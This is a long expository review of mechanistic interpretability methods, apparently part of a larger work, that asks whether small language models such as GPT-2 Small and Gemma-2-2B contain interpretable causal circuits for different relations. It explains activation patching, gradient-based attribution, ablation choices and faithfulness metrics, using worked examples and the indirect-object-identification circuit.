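# Whether small language models contain interpretable causal circuits for different kinds of relations

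## Relations, small models and circuits

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", a model that learned the fact in training gives "Paris" a high score. To do this, it has to combine a subject, "France", with a relation, "capital of", which links each country to a city. "France" alone fits "French" or "Europe" just as well, and "capital" alone fits nearly two hundred cities. The question is whether a small model combines the subject and relation in a compact set of parts that people can find, understand and check by experiment, and whether the answer is the same for other relations, such as a word and its opposite or two numbers and their sum.

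"Small" here means up to about 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and has long been a standard model to study. Google's Gemma-2-2B, with roughly 2 billion, is a common newer choice.

### From prompt to answer

Both models are transformers, like nearly all current language models. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the example has five, one for each word. Each token gets a vector (a list of numbers), which the model's layers change step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each part of the model takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so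 whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some part deletes it.

Attention heads and MLP blocks do this adding. An attention head takes information from the stream at one token's position and adds it to the stream at another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons, each a single number that depends on the input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top candidate for the next word.

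The final word in the example, "is", is not enough to predict the answer. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which can use only the current token to predict the next one. Such a model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it would have to continue "The capital of France is" and "My favourite colour is" in the same way. In a real transformer, attention heads must therefore move information about France and about capitals to the position of "is", and MLP blocks can transform this information before or after the heads move it.

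*Relation Before Entity* (2026) compares how early the relation and the subject of a prompt determine the answer in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and one larger model of 8 billion. The experiments copied internal values from one prompt's run into another's and recorded the layer from which the copied relation or subject showed in the answer. The relation showed 10 to 16 tested layers before the subject did. Information about the subject was available early at the subject's own token, but it determined the answer at the final position only in later layers.

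An attention head or a whole MLP block counts as one component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 components in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, few enough to switch off one at a time. The models in their study have far more neurons, between 229,376 and 350,208.

### What a circuit is

The idea of a circuit came from research on vision. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and proposed that its features (directions in a layer's activity, often single neurons) form circuits through the weights that connect them. They defined a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network". For example, the incoming weights of one car-detecting neuron make it respond to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues called their claims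 speculative but described a test that could count against them, which is that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when someone edits its weights.

They also encountered many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are still a problem for the field. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single connection covers 25 pairs of meanings, and we can learn little about any one pair from its weight.

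Elhage and colleagues brought the circuits approach to language models in 2021. They studied toy models with at most two layers and left out MLP blocks, partly because they had had much less success in understanding them. This is a serious omission for factual relations, such as the one between France and its capital, because much of the later research suggests that MLP blocks are important for factual recall.

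Work on full language models usually takes components as the units. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, represent the model as a directed graph G = (N, E), where each node in N is a component and each edge in E is a direct causal path from one component to another. A circuit is a subgraph C = (N_C, E_C) responsible for some behaviour. Since all components add to the same stream, a head in an early layer can have an edge to an MLP block many layers later, so there are far more edges than components. Researchers search for the subgraph by changing internal values and measuring or estimating the effect on the output.

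The behaviour has no formal definition. Rai and colleagues point out that a task such as addition is a human concept, and the search for a circuit uses only a dataset of prompts to represent it. So a "circuit for capitals" is strictly a circuit for one list of prompts about capitals.

### Five kinds of relation

Relations differ in where the answer comes from, so a model is unlikely to handle them all in the same way. Five kinds of relation recur in the research.

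| Kind of relation | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Link visible in the prompt | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary |
| Stored fact | The capital of France is | Paris |
| Word meaning | The opposite of hot is | cold |
| Link between clauses | The road was icy, so the driver | a consequence, such as "slowed" |
| Arithmetic | 10 + 50 = | 60 |

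The first prompt already contains the answer, and the model only has to select the right name. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text is the same kind of task. So is making a verb agree with its subject, because the subject that determines the verb's form is in the sentence.

A stored fact is different because "Paris" appears nowhere in the prompt and has to come from the model's weights. The answer to a question about word meaning also has to come from the weights, though it concerns vocabulary more than the world. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) distinguishes four such relations: synonyms (happy and joyful), antonyms (happy and sad), hypernyms, or more general terms (dog to animal), and hyponyms, or more specific ones (dog to beagle).

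Linguists call links between clauses discourse relations. *For What Reason?* (2026) examines two of them, causation and antithesis. Causation ties an action to its consequence, and antithesis sets contrasting ideas side by side in parallel phrasing. Prompts that test these relations rarely have one correct next word. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) addresses this by changing the connective between the clauses, such as "so" or "but", and comparing the model's predictions before and after. Few circuit studies cover discourse relations, and *Discursive Circuits* is the only earlier one that *For What Reason?* cites.

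Arithmetic looks like the simplest case. It differs from other relations in that no model can store every sum as a separate fact, though a model could well have memorised the small ones. Rai and colleagues, following earlier studies, use only sums whose numbers and results are single tokens, so that the model gives the whole answer in one prediction.

These kinds of relations overlap. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studies how Gemma-2 2B works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. In one task, which pairs countries with capitals, the model has to infer the relation from the examples and recall the capital from stored knowledge. *Relation Before Entity* uses the same tests for capitals, opposites and past tenses because it treats each relation as a transformation of an input item.

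### Information that is readable and information that is used

A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first identifying Texas and then Austin, or by using a memorised link from Dallas directly to Austin. *MicroLens* (2026) tries to distinguish the two in Gemma-3-4B-it with a tool that labels the internal vector at each layer with a word. For cities in the United States, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of cases, typically with the state at layer 23 of 34 and the capital at layer 27. For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, which is consistent with a memorised shortcut.

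But the order of appearance is only suggestive, because "Texas" might show up at layer 23 without any later part of the model depending on it. Testing this requires replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California and checking whether the answer changes to Sacramento. Earlier researchers got that result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

The distinction matters because it is easy to read information from a model's internal vectors. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from those vectors. A probe for "France" will succeed at the token "France" simply because the word is in the input. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two safeguards. The first is a control task, which gives words random labels. If a probe learns these as well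 as the real labels, it has merely memorised the words. The second goes back to Elazar and colleagues, who found the direction that a probe relies on, deleted it from the model's vectors and measured how much the model's performance dropped.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give the clearest demonstration that information can be readable inside a model without the model relying on it, though their models are about a thousand times smaller than GPT-2 Small. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The position of that open bracket was readable inside the model, as were the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Deleting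 the directions for depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and deleting a small set of directions for distance barely reduced it. Blocking the one attention link from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one.

The same architecture gave a similar result on subject-verb agreement in template sentences, where blocking the link between verb and subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. However, further tests by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the attention head does use depth and distance when it computes where to attend. Even if the model can do without a piece of information at one point in its computation, it may still use that information elsewhere.

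Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading a variable from a model's vectors with intervening on those vectors, using six Pythia models, four of them under 4 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. After 1,000 training steps, a probe could identify the target variable almost perfectly at every model size. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, pushing the vectors along the probe's direction affected the answer no more than random pushes of equal size. I would not rely heavily on this figure, because a push in one direction at one site is a mild intervention, and near-perfect reading so early in training suggests that the probe was picking up something in the wording of the prompts. The result is still good evidence against assuming that a probe's direction can be used to control the model's behaviour.

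The same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses appears at the level of individual features in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares features that matter both to a true/false probe and to the model's answer with features that matter only to the probe. Switching off the shared features flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for the probe-only features. Diera and Scherp also intervened on internal features, but they measured the effect on their probe and explicitly make no claim about the model's next word, so their results concern only what a probe can read.

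### What a full "yes" requires

Li and Subramani list four of the conditions that parts of a small model must meet to count as an interpretable causal circuit for a relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals. The parts must be necessary, so that the model gets capitals wrong when someone removes them. They must be sufficient, so that the model still gets capitals right when only they remain intact. They must be consistent, because if the model uses one set of heads for France and another for Japan, it has no single circuit for capitals. They must also be specific to the relation. Removing a component that the model needs for every kind of text would also ruin its answers about capitals, but would reveal little about how it finds them.

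A circuit could pass all four tests and still be a list of component numbers that nobody understands, so it must also be readable in a stronger sense than the one above, with people able to say what each part contributes. Polysemantic neurons make this hard. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that they make circuits of raw neurons dense and noisy, and use sparse autoencoders instead. These are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set, where each feature tends to respond to one kind of content, such as sports or a particular emotion. Using features makes the graph to search much larger. The features also reconstruct the model's activity with some error, so even a neat circuit of features must still be tested by intervening on the model.

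Researchers disagree about how often small models meet these requirements. Some think readable circuits exist and better tools will reveal them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) tries to do this for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B by identifying the heads and MLP blocks involved and tracing what passes between them. Others think it depends on the relation, so a model may select a name from the prompt through a short, traceable path but spread the meaning of a word or the calculation of a sum across many components. A third group cites results like those of Li and Subramani and of Rai and colleagues to argue that the search methods are misleading, because a circuit that reproduces a behaviour can merge several mechanisms and can matter nearly as much to unrelated tasks as to its own.

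## How patching and attribution find a circuit

A search for a circuit takes seven steps. Researchers pick a behaviour that the model performs, build clean and corrupted prompts, choose a metric, patch values from one run into another, rank the model's parts by their effect, keep the top-ranked parts and test the resulting circuit. A small example with invented numbers illustrates the arithmetic. Its clean prompt is "The capital of France is" and its corrupted prompt is "The capital of Italy is".

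### Behaviour, prompts and metric

The first step, checking that the model can do the task, is easy to neglect because a search returns scores either way. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models. On prompts such as "Roses, and other", which call for a more general term, Gemma-2-2B gave the expected word 98.0% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B only 29.6%. We would learn little about how models find general terms from a circuit in Qwen3-1.7B, because it usually fails to find them. Filtering the prompts helps. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, kept 198 prompts of the same kind after dropping those on which GPT-2 Small barely favoured the right answer.

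The corrupted prompt should have the same structure as the clean one but a different answer. It should also have the same number of tokens, so that the value at each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

The usual metric is the logit difference. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4.0 on the France prompt and -3.0 on the Italy prompt. The gap of 7.0 is the whole effect of changing the country, and researchers try to trace it to particular components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this metric because each component's addition to the residual stream changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Probabilities change less regularly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still,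 because a head can contribute substantially without changing which word the model ranks first.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch only damages the run. If the damage makes the model score Paris and Rome equally in the Italy run, the logit difference rises from -3.0 to 0. This looks like a recovery of 3.0 out of 7.0, although the patch gave the model no information about France. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

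### Patching in two directions

Activation patching starts with a run on the Italy prompt, during which the researcher saves every internal value. The researcher then runs the France prompt, overwrites the output of one head with its saved value and lets the rest of the model continue from there. If M is the metric, a the head's clean output and a′ its corrupted output, then

effect = M(clean run with a replaced by a′) − M(clean run).

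Suppose this lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.2. The effect is -2.8, and its size is 0.40 of the 7.0 gap. Repeating the procedure for every component gives a ranking of components.

Copying this head's value from the corrupted run into the clean one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the head's clean value is necessary for the model to keep favoring Paris. Denoising does the reverse. It copies the head's value from the France run into the Italy run and tests whether that value is sufficient to bring Paris back. The results can differ widely. Denoising the same head might raise the logit difference only from -3.0 to -2.3, closing 0.10 of the gap, in which case the model needs the head for the answer but the head can do little alone.

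Heimersheim and Nanda trace such mismatches to how parts combine. An MLP block might produce "Paris" only if one head delivers "France" and another delivers "capital". If the corrupted prompt changes both words, noising either head breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other input is still wrong. A search that only uses denoising will therefore overlook parts that work jointly. Now suppose two heads both deliver "France" and one is enough. Denoising either restores the answer, but noising one has no effect because the other still supplies the country, so a search that only uses noising will overlook duplicated parts.

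Duplication makes it harder to measure a head's contribution in language models. When researchers switched off a head that copies the right name in indirect object identification, a backup head became active and partly compensated, so the original head's measured effect was smaller than its usual contribution.

Denoising can also give too much credit to late components. A late component's clean value already contains the results of everything before it, so copying that value alone may restore the answer. The earlier components may still matter.

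*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects more generally to how researchers report these experiments. A patch that changes the output on average shows that the patched parts are one way to control the behaviour. Other pathways may work equally well, and an average does not establish that the parts were necessary for any particular prompt. The paper recommends testing in both directions as a practical step, though not a full solution.

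### What the corrupted prompt exposes

Patching can only detect parts whose values differ between the two runs. The word "capital" appears in both the France prompt and the Italy prompt, so a head that carries only the relation has the same value in both. Copying that value from one run to the other changes nothing, so the head scores zero no matter how much the model relies on it. This pair of prompts can therefore reveal the parts that carry the subject, but not those that carry the relation.

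To find the parts of the model that carry the relation, a researcher has to keep "France" and change "capital" to "currency", then compare the logits for "Paris" and "euro". Parts that carry only the country no longer show up in the results. A head that picks out a fact about France in response to the word "capital" would show up whether the researcher changed the country or the relation, because its output depends on both words.

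Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Switching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the parts that determine which attribute the model retrieves, and translating the sentence into Italian locates the parts that register the language. Heimersheim and Nanda offer these only as illustrations and report no measurements for them. *Relation Before Entity* also had to vary the subject and the relation separately to compare them.

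Even for indirect object identification, researchers corrupt the prompt in different ways. In the prompt about Mary and John at the store, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) replaces all the names with three unrelated ones. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) swaps the roles of the two people. The first change mainly exposes parts that detect a repeated name, while the second also exposes parts that carry the names. Two circuits for the same task can therefore differ because they were found with different corruptions.

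Heimersheim and Nanda advise making narrow changes to the prompt while exploring, to learn what each component responds to. Confirming a finished circuit requires a wide set of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. By that standard, researchers who claim to have found the circuit for capitals need to test it on prompts that change the country and prompts that change the relation.

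### Estimating effects with gradients

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every part it tests. That is manageable for a few hundred components but slow for the edges between them, of which Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the metric. For each number in a head's output, the gradient gives the rate at which the metric would change if that number changed slightly. The estimate is

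estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g,

where g is the gradient of M with respect to the head's output, taken in the clean run, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose the head's output consists of two numbers. The gradient is (0.5, -1.0) and the change from the France run to the Italy run is (-2.0, 1.0). The estimate is 0.5 × (-2.0) + (-1.0) × 1.0 = -2.0, while actual patching gave -2.8. The estimate is too small because it applies the slope at the starting point to the whole change. In a real model the slope changes along the way, because attention, normalisation and the MLP blocks in later layers all respond nonlinearly to their inputs. If the slope here steepened evenly from -2.0 at the clean value to -3.6 at the corrupted value, its average would be -2.8, the true effect.

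The estimate can also be too large. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimates with true effects in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. Attribution scores explained only 27% of the variation in the patching scores and were on average about twice as large. For the edge with the largest error, the curve flattened as the activation moved toward the corrupted value, so the straight-line estimate was too high. Even so, circuits built from attribution scores matched earlier hand-made circuits better overall than circuits from a slower search that used real patching. A rough ranking can evidently recover many of the parts that people had already identified, though hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard.

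Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined where the error comes from in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. It comes mostly from the network after the patched component. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting a component alone cannot reveal whether its estimate is reliable. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term,

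corrected estimate = (a′ − a) · g + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a),

where the matrix H describes how the gradient itself changes as the head's output changes. In the example the added term is -0.8, which corrects -2.0 to -2.8 exactly, because the slope there changes evenly. In real models a smaller error remains, and dividing the change into several steps reduces it. The size of the added term relative to the first estimate, here 0.8/2.0 = 0.40, also serves as a warning. Zhang and Wang propose to screen every component cheaply and correct only those with a high value.

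### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to connections. Since a component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, patching an edge from sender u to receiver v means changing what v receives from u while every other component still receives the clean value. Syed and colleagues estimate the effect as

EAP score(u→v) = (u′ − u) · g(v),

where u and u′ now stand for the sender's clean and corrupted outputs and g(v) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input. The change in the sender is the same for all its edges, and only the gradient differs. By the chain rule, the scores of all the edges leaving a head add up to the attribution score of the head itself. In the example, the head's -2.0 might consist of -1.5 through one MLP block and -0.5 directly to the output.

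A gradient from a single point can fail completely. If the metric is flat at the clean input, the gradient and the score are both zero, even if the metric falls steeply a little further on. This always happens with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular metric that measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. At the clean input the predictions have not moved, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

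EAP-IG repairs this with integrated gradients, a technique that Hanna and colleagues took from research on which input words matter to a prediction. It averages the gradient over K points on the straight line between the corrupted input x′ and the clean input x:

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates how much a task metric would change if the edge from node u to node v carried u's output on a corrupted input instead of its output on the clean input. The score for the edge is (u′ − u) · (1/K) Σ g(v; xₖ), where u and u′ are the node's clean and corrupted outputs and g(v; xₖ) is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input when the model runs on xₖ. The sum covers K evenly spaced points between the corrupted input embeddings x′ and the clean ones x, given by xₖ = x′ + (k/K)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, K.

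The points are blends of the two prompts' token vectors, partway between "France" and "Italy". Hanna and colleagues use K = 5. If the slope changed along this line as it does in the example, the five values would be -3.28, -2.96, -2.64, -2.32 and -2.00. Their average would be -2.64, which is much closer to -2.8 than the single-gradient estimate of -2.0 is.

In GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores correlated more strongly than EAP scores with the true patching effects, with correlations above 0.8 on each task, and agreed better with them on which few dozen edges mattered most. The EAP-IG scores were not consistently closer in size to the true effects, perhaps because blending the inputs changes every component at once, whereas a patch changes one.

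### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient:

RelP estimate = (a′ − a) · ρ.

The coefficient ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. This method starts with the metric at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each part's share among its inputs by fixed rules intended to preserve the total. The rules treat some nonlinear steps as linear. For example, a normalisation layer divides its input by a number that depends on that input, and the rule holds this number constant. RelP needs no more runs than attribution patching, but someone has to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

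Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. The table gives each estimate's correlation with the true effects, rounded to two decimal places, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern. AtP stands for attribution patching.

| Model (parameters) | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: AtP | Attention: RelP | MLP: AtP | MLP: RelP |
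|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
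| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B (a larger model) | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP tracked the true effects more closely than plain attribution patching everywhere except for attention in GPT-2 Small. Plain attribution patching already estimated the effects of attention well in most of the small models, but its estimates for MLP blocks were much worse, and in GPT-2 Large they were unrelated to the true effects. MLP blocks seem to contribute much of a model's recall of stored facts, so a search based on plain gradients could easily misjudge the components that supply "Paris". However, this evidence comes from a task whose answer is in the prompt, and the same correlations may not hold for capitals or opposites. The figures for Qwen2-7B also show that RelP does not solve the problem in every model.

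RelP also works for edges, since it only replaces the gradient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses RelP in place of the gradient in the two best attribution methods from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, in one step instead of ten.

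### Where in the prompt a part matters

Most automatic searches add up an edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt. An edge that scores 2.0 at "France" and -1.9 at "is" would total 0.1 and rank near the bottom despite two large effects. Summing can also cause the opposite error, ranking an edge with small effects at every token above one with a large effect at a single token.

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. For the first, they ranked the edges with and without letting scores cancel across positions, and the two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their edges. When they used the same method on different samples of the data, the lists differed in only 3.9%. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

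Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives every edge a separate score at each position. It also scores the links that attention creates between positions. An attention head compares a query from the receiving token with a key from each earlier token to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. PEAP estimates the effect of corrupting the query, key and value separately, so it can distinguish a head that attends to the wrong position from one that attends to the right position but copies the wrong content.

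Positions are hard to compare when prompts differ in length. "France" is one token, but "Saudi Arabia" is at least two. Haklay and colleagues use a schema to divide every prompt into labelled stretches, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each stretch. Writing a schema takes some knowledge of the task, so they also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do it. For GPT-2 Small, Claude's schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those based on human schemas when Claude was given information about which tokens most affected the answer.

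On a task where GPT-2 Small had to complete a span of years, position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones while using orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every position. Position-aware circuits are still easier to interpret, because they show the token at which each part acts.

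### Cutting off and testing

Once every edge has a score, researchers decide how many to keep. Most studies rank edges by the absolute size of the score, because some heads consistently make the right answer less likely. Leaving those heads out can produce a circuit that outperforms the full model and therefore describes it poorly. The cut-off is a matter of convention. Kisako and colleagues use the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit whose faithfulness exceeds 0.85. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They select edges with a greedy search, then remove any component that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections.

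To test the circuit, the researcher runs the clean prompt but replaces what flows along every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. Information about France can then reach the output only through the circuit. Faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m − b′)/(b − b′),

where m is the metric with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's score on the clean prompts and b′ its score on the corrupted ones. If the circuit alone scores 3.3 in the example, its faithfulness is (3.3 + 3.0)/(4.0 + 3.0) = 6.3/7.0 = 0.90. A circuit that contributes nothing scores 0, and one that reproduces the model exactly scores 1.

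Published figures are not always comparable. Haklay and colleagues divide the circuit's score by the full model's score without subtracting the corrupted baseline, which would give the same circuit 3.3/4.0, or about 0.83. They also report how often the circuit's top word matches the model's. Kisako and colleagues calculate the ratio for each prompt pair before averaging, and warn that a small gap between the clean and corrupted scores inflates it. If the gap were only 0.2, a shift of 0.1 would count as half the behaviour.

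These tests showed in 2024 how much the search method matters. On prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Albania", Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits scored at least 0.2 higher on faithfulness than EAP circuits at every size. On subject-verb agreement, EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. Pruning removed its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits entirely because none of their parts were connected to the input. If Hanna and colleagues had used only EAP, they might have concluded that GPT-2 Small has no compact circuit for agreement, when the problem was the gradient EAP relied on.

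EAP-IG also fell short on indirect object identification, where circuits based on real activation patching quickly passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG stalled at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference. Even real patching can miss edges that matter only in combination, because it scores each edge alone.

### What to put in place of a missing part

Testing a circuit also requires choosing how to switch components off. The simplest method is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. But later layers may never have received a zero output from that component in training, so they can malfunction even when the component had nothing to do with the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive for this reason, so a circuit needed more components to keep performing well.

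Adding random noise to the input has a similar drawback, and its effect depends heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly too little, the model can still produce the right answer.

Two other choices keep the model closer to its normal state. Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, as in the faithfulness test above, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. Both remove only what varies between the prompts. If every prompt asks for a capital, a head's average output still contains what the prompts share, such as the information that the answer is a city. A circuit for capitals can then omit the head that supplies this information and still appear complete, whereas zero ablation would expose the omission. Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main tests of necessity and specificity, then repeated the tests with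 averages over the corrupted prompts.

Another option, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that least reduces the model's performance. *MIB* compares this method with using averages and corrupted values, but notes that finding the constant becomes impractical as models grow.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in the units they ablated, the replacement value, the token positions and whether they removed the circuit or everything else. Several of these choices seem minor but considerably changed the measured faithfulness of a given circuit. For example, the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, for indirect object identification, was described by its discoverers as a set of connections, but they tested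 it by ablating whole heads. This test is easier to pass because it leaves every connection among the remaining heads intact, including those outside the described circuit.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. A score such as 0.90 for capitals therefore means little unless we know which corrupted prompts and replacement values produced it.

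## The case for readable circuits: relations visible in the prompt

Researchers who think small models contain readable circuits can point to several examples, most of them in GPT-2 Small. In each one, they identified the circuit's parts, described what each part does and tested the description by intervening on the model. The prompts in these examples contain either the answer or an item that comes before it in a familiar order, as Monday comes before Tuesday.

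### Indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. One way to solve the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any that occurs twice and give the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does much the same thing with 26 of its 144 attention heads.

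They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This variant of activation patching changes only what one chosen receiver gets from a head and keeps the other heads' outputs at their original values. This separates the head's direct effect on the answer from effects that pass through other heads. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names.

The 26 heads form seven groups. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the second clause, here John.

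| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | Use the record at "went" to give the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final word | Pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
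| Name movers | 3 | final word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final word | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final word | Take over the copying when the name movers are off |

Researchers number heads by layer and then by position within it, counting from zero. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers, and patching their direct paths to the output reduced the logit difference more than patching any other head's. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that they copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal vectors for many names, passed them through each head's weights and converted the result directly into word scores. The original name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

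The experiments on the S-inhibition heads are the most detailed part of the work. These heads could tell the name movers which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (the fourth word). Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts where one or both were wrong. With the position reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to -0.99. With both reversed, it fell to -3.16, so the model now favoured John almost as strongly as it had favoured Mary. A simple sum fits the results with an average error of 7% of the original score:

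logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal,

where each signal is 1 if it is correct and -1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it concerns an unrelated name. Position matters more, so these heads work mainly as a pointer to a place in the sentence.

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues set every other head to its average over the three-name prompts. This figure is the circuit's score divided by the full model's, with no corrupted baseline subtracted. The test also left all the MLP blocks running. The model could still do the task when they removed any single MLP block except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. The circuit therefore describes how information about the names moves around the model, but not what the MLP blocks do to it.

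The description did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked John above Mary rose from 0.7% to 23%. Inserting a sentence about John instead left the share at 0.4%, so the increase was not caused simply by adding a sentence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

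### Backup heads

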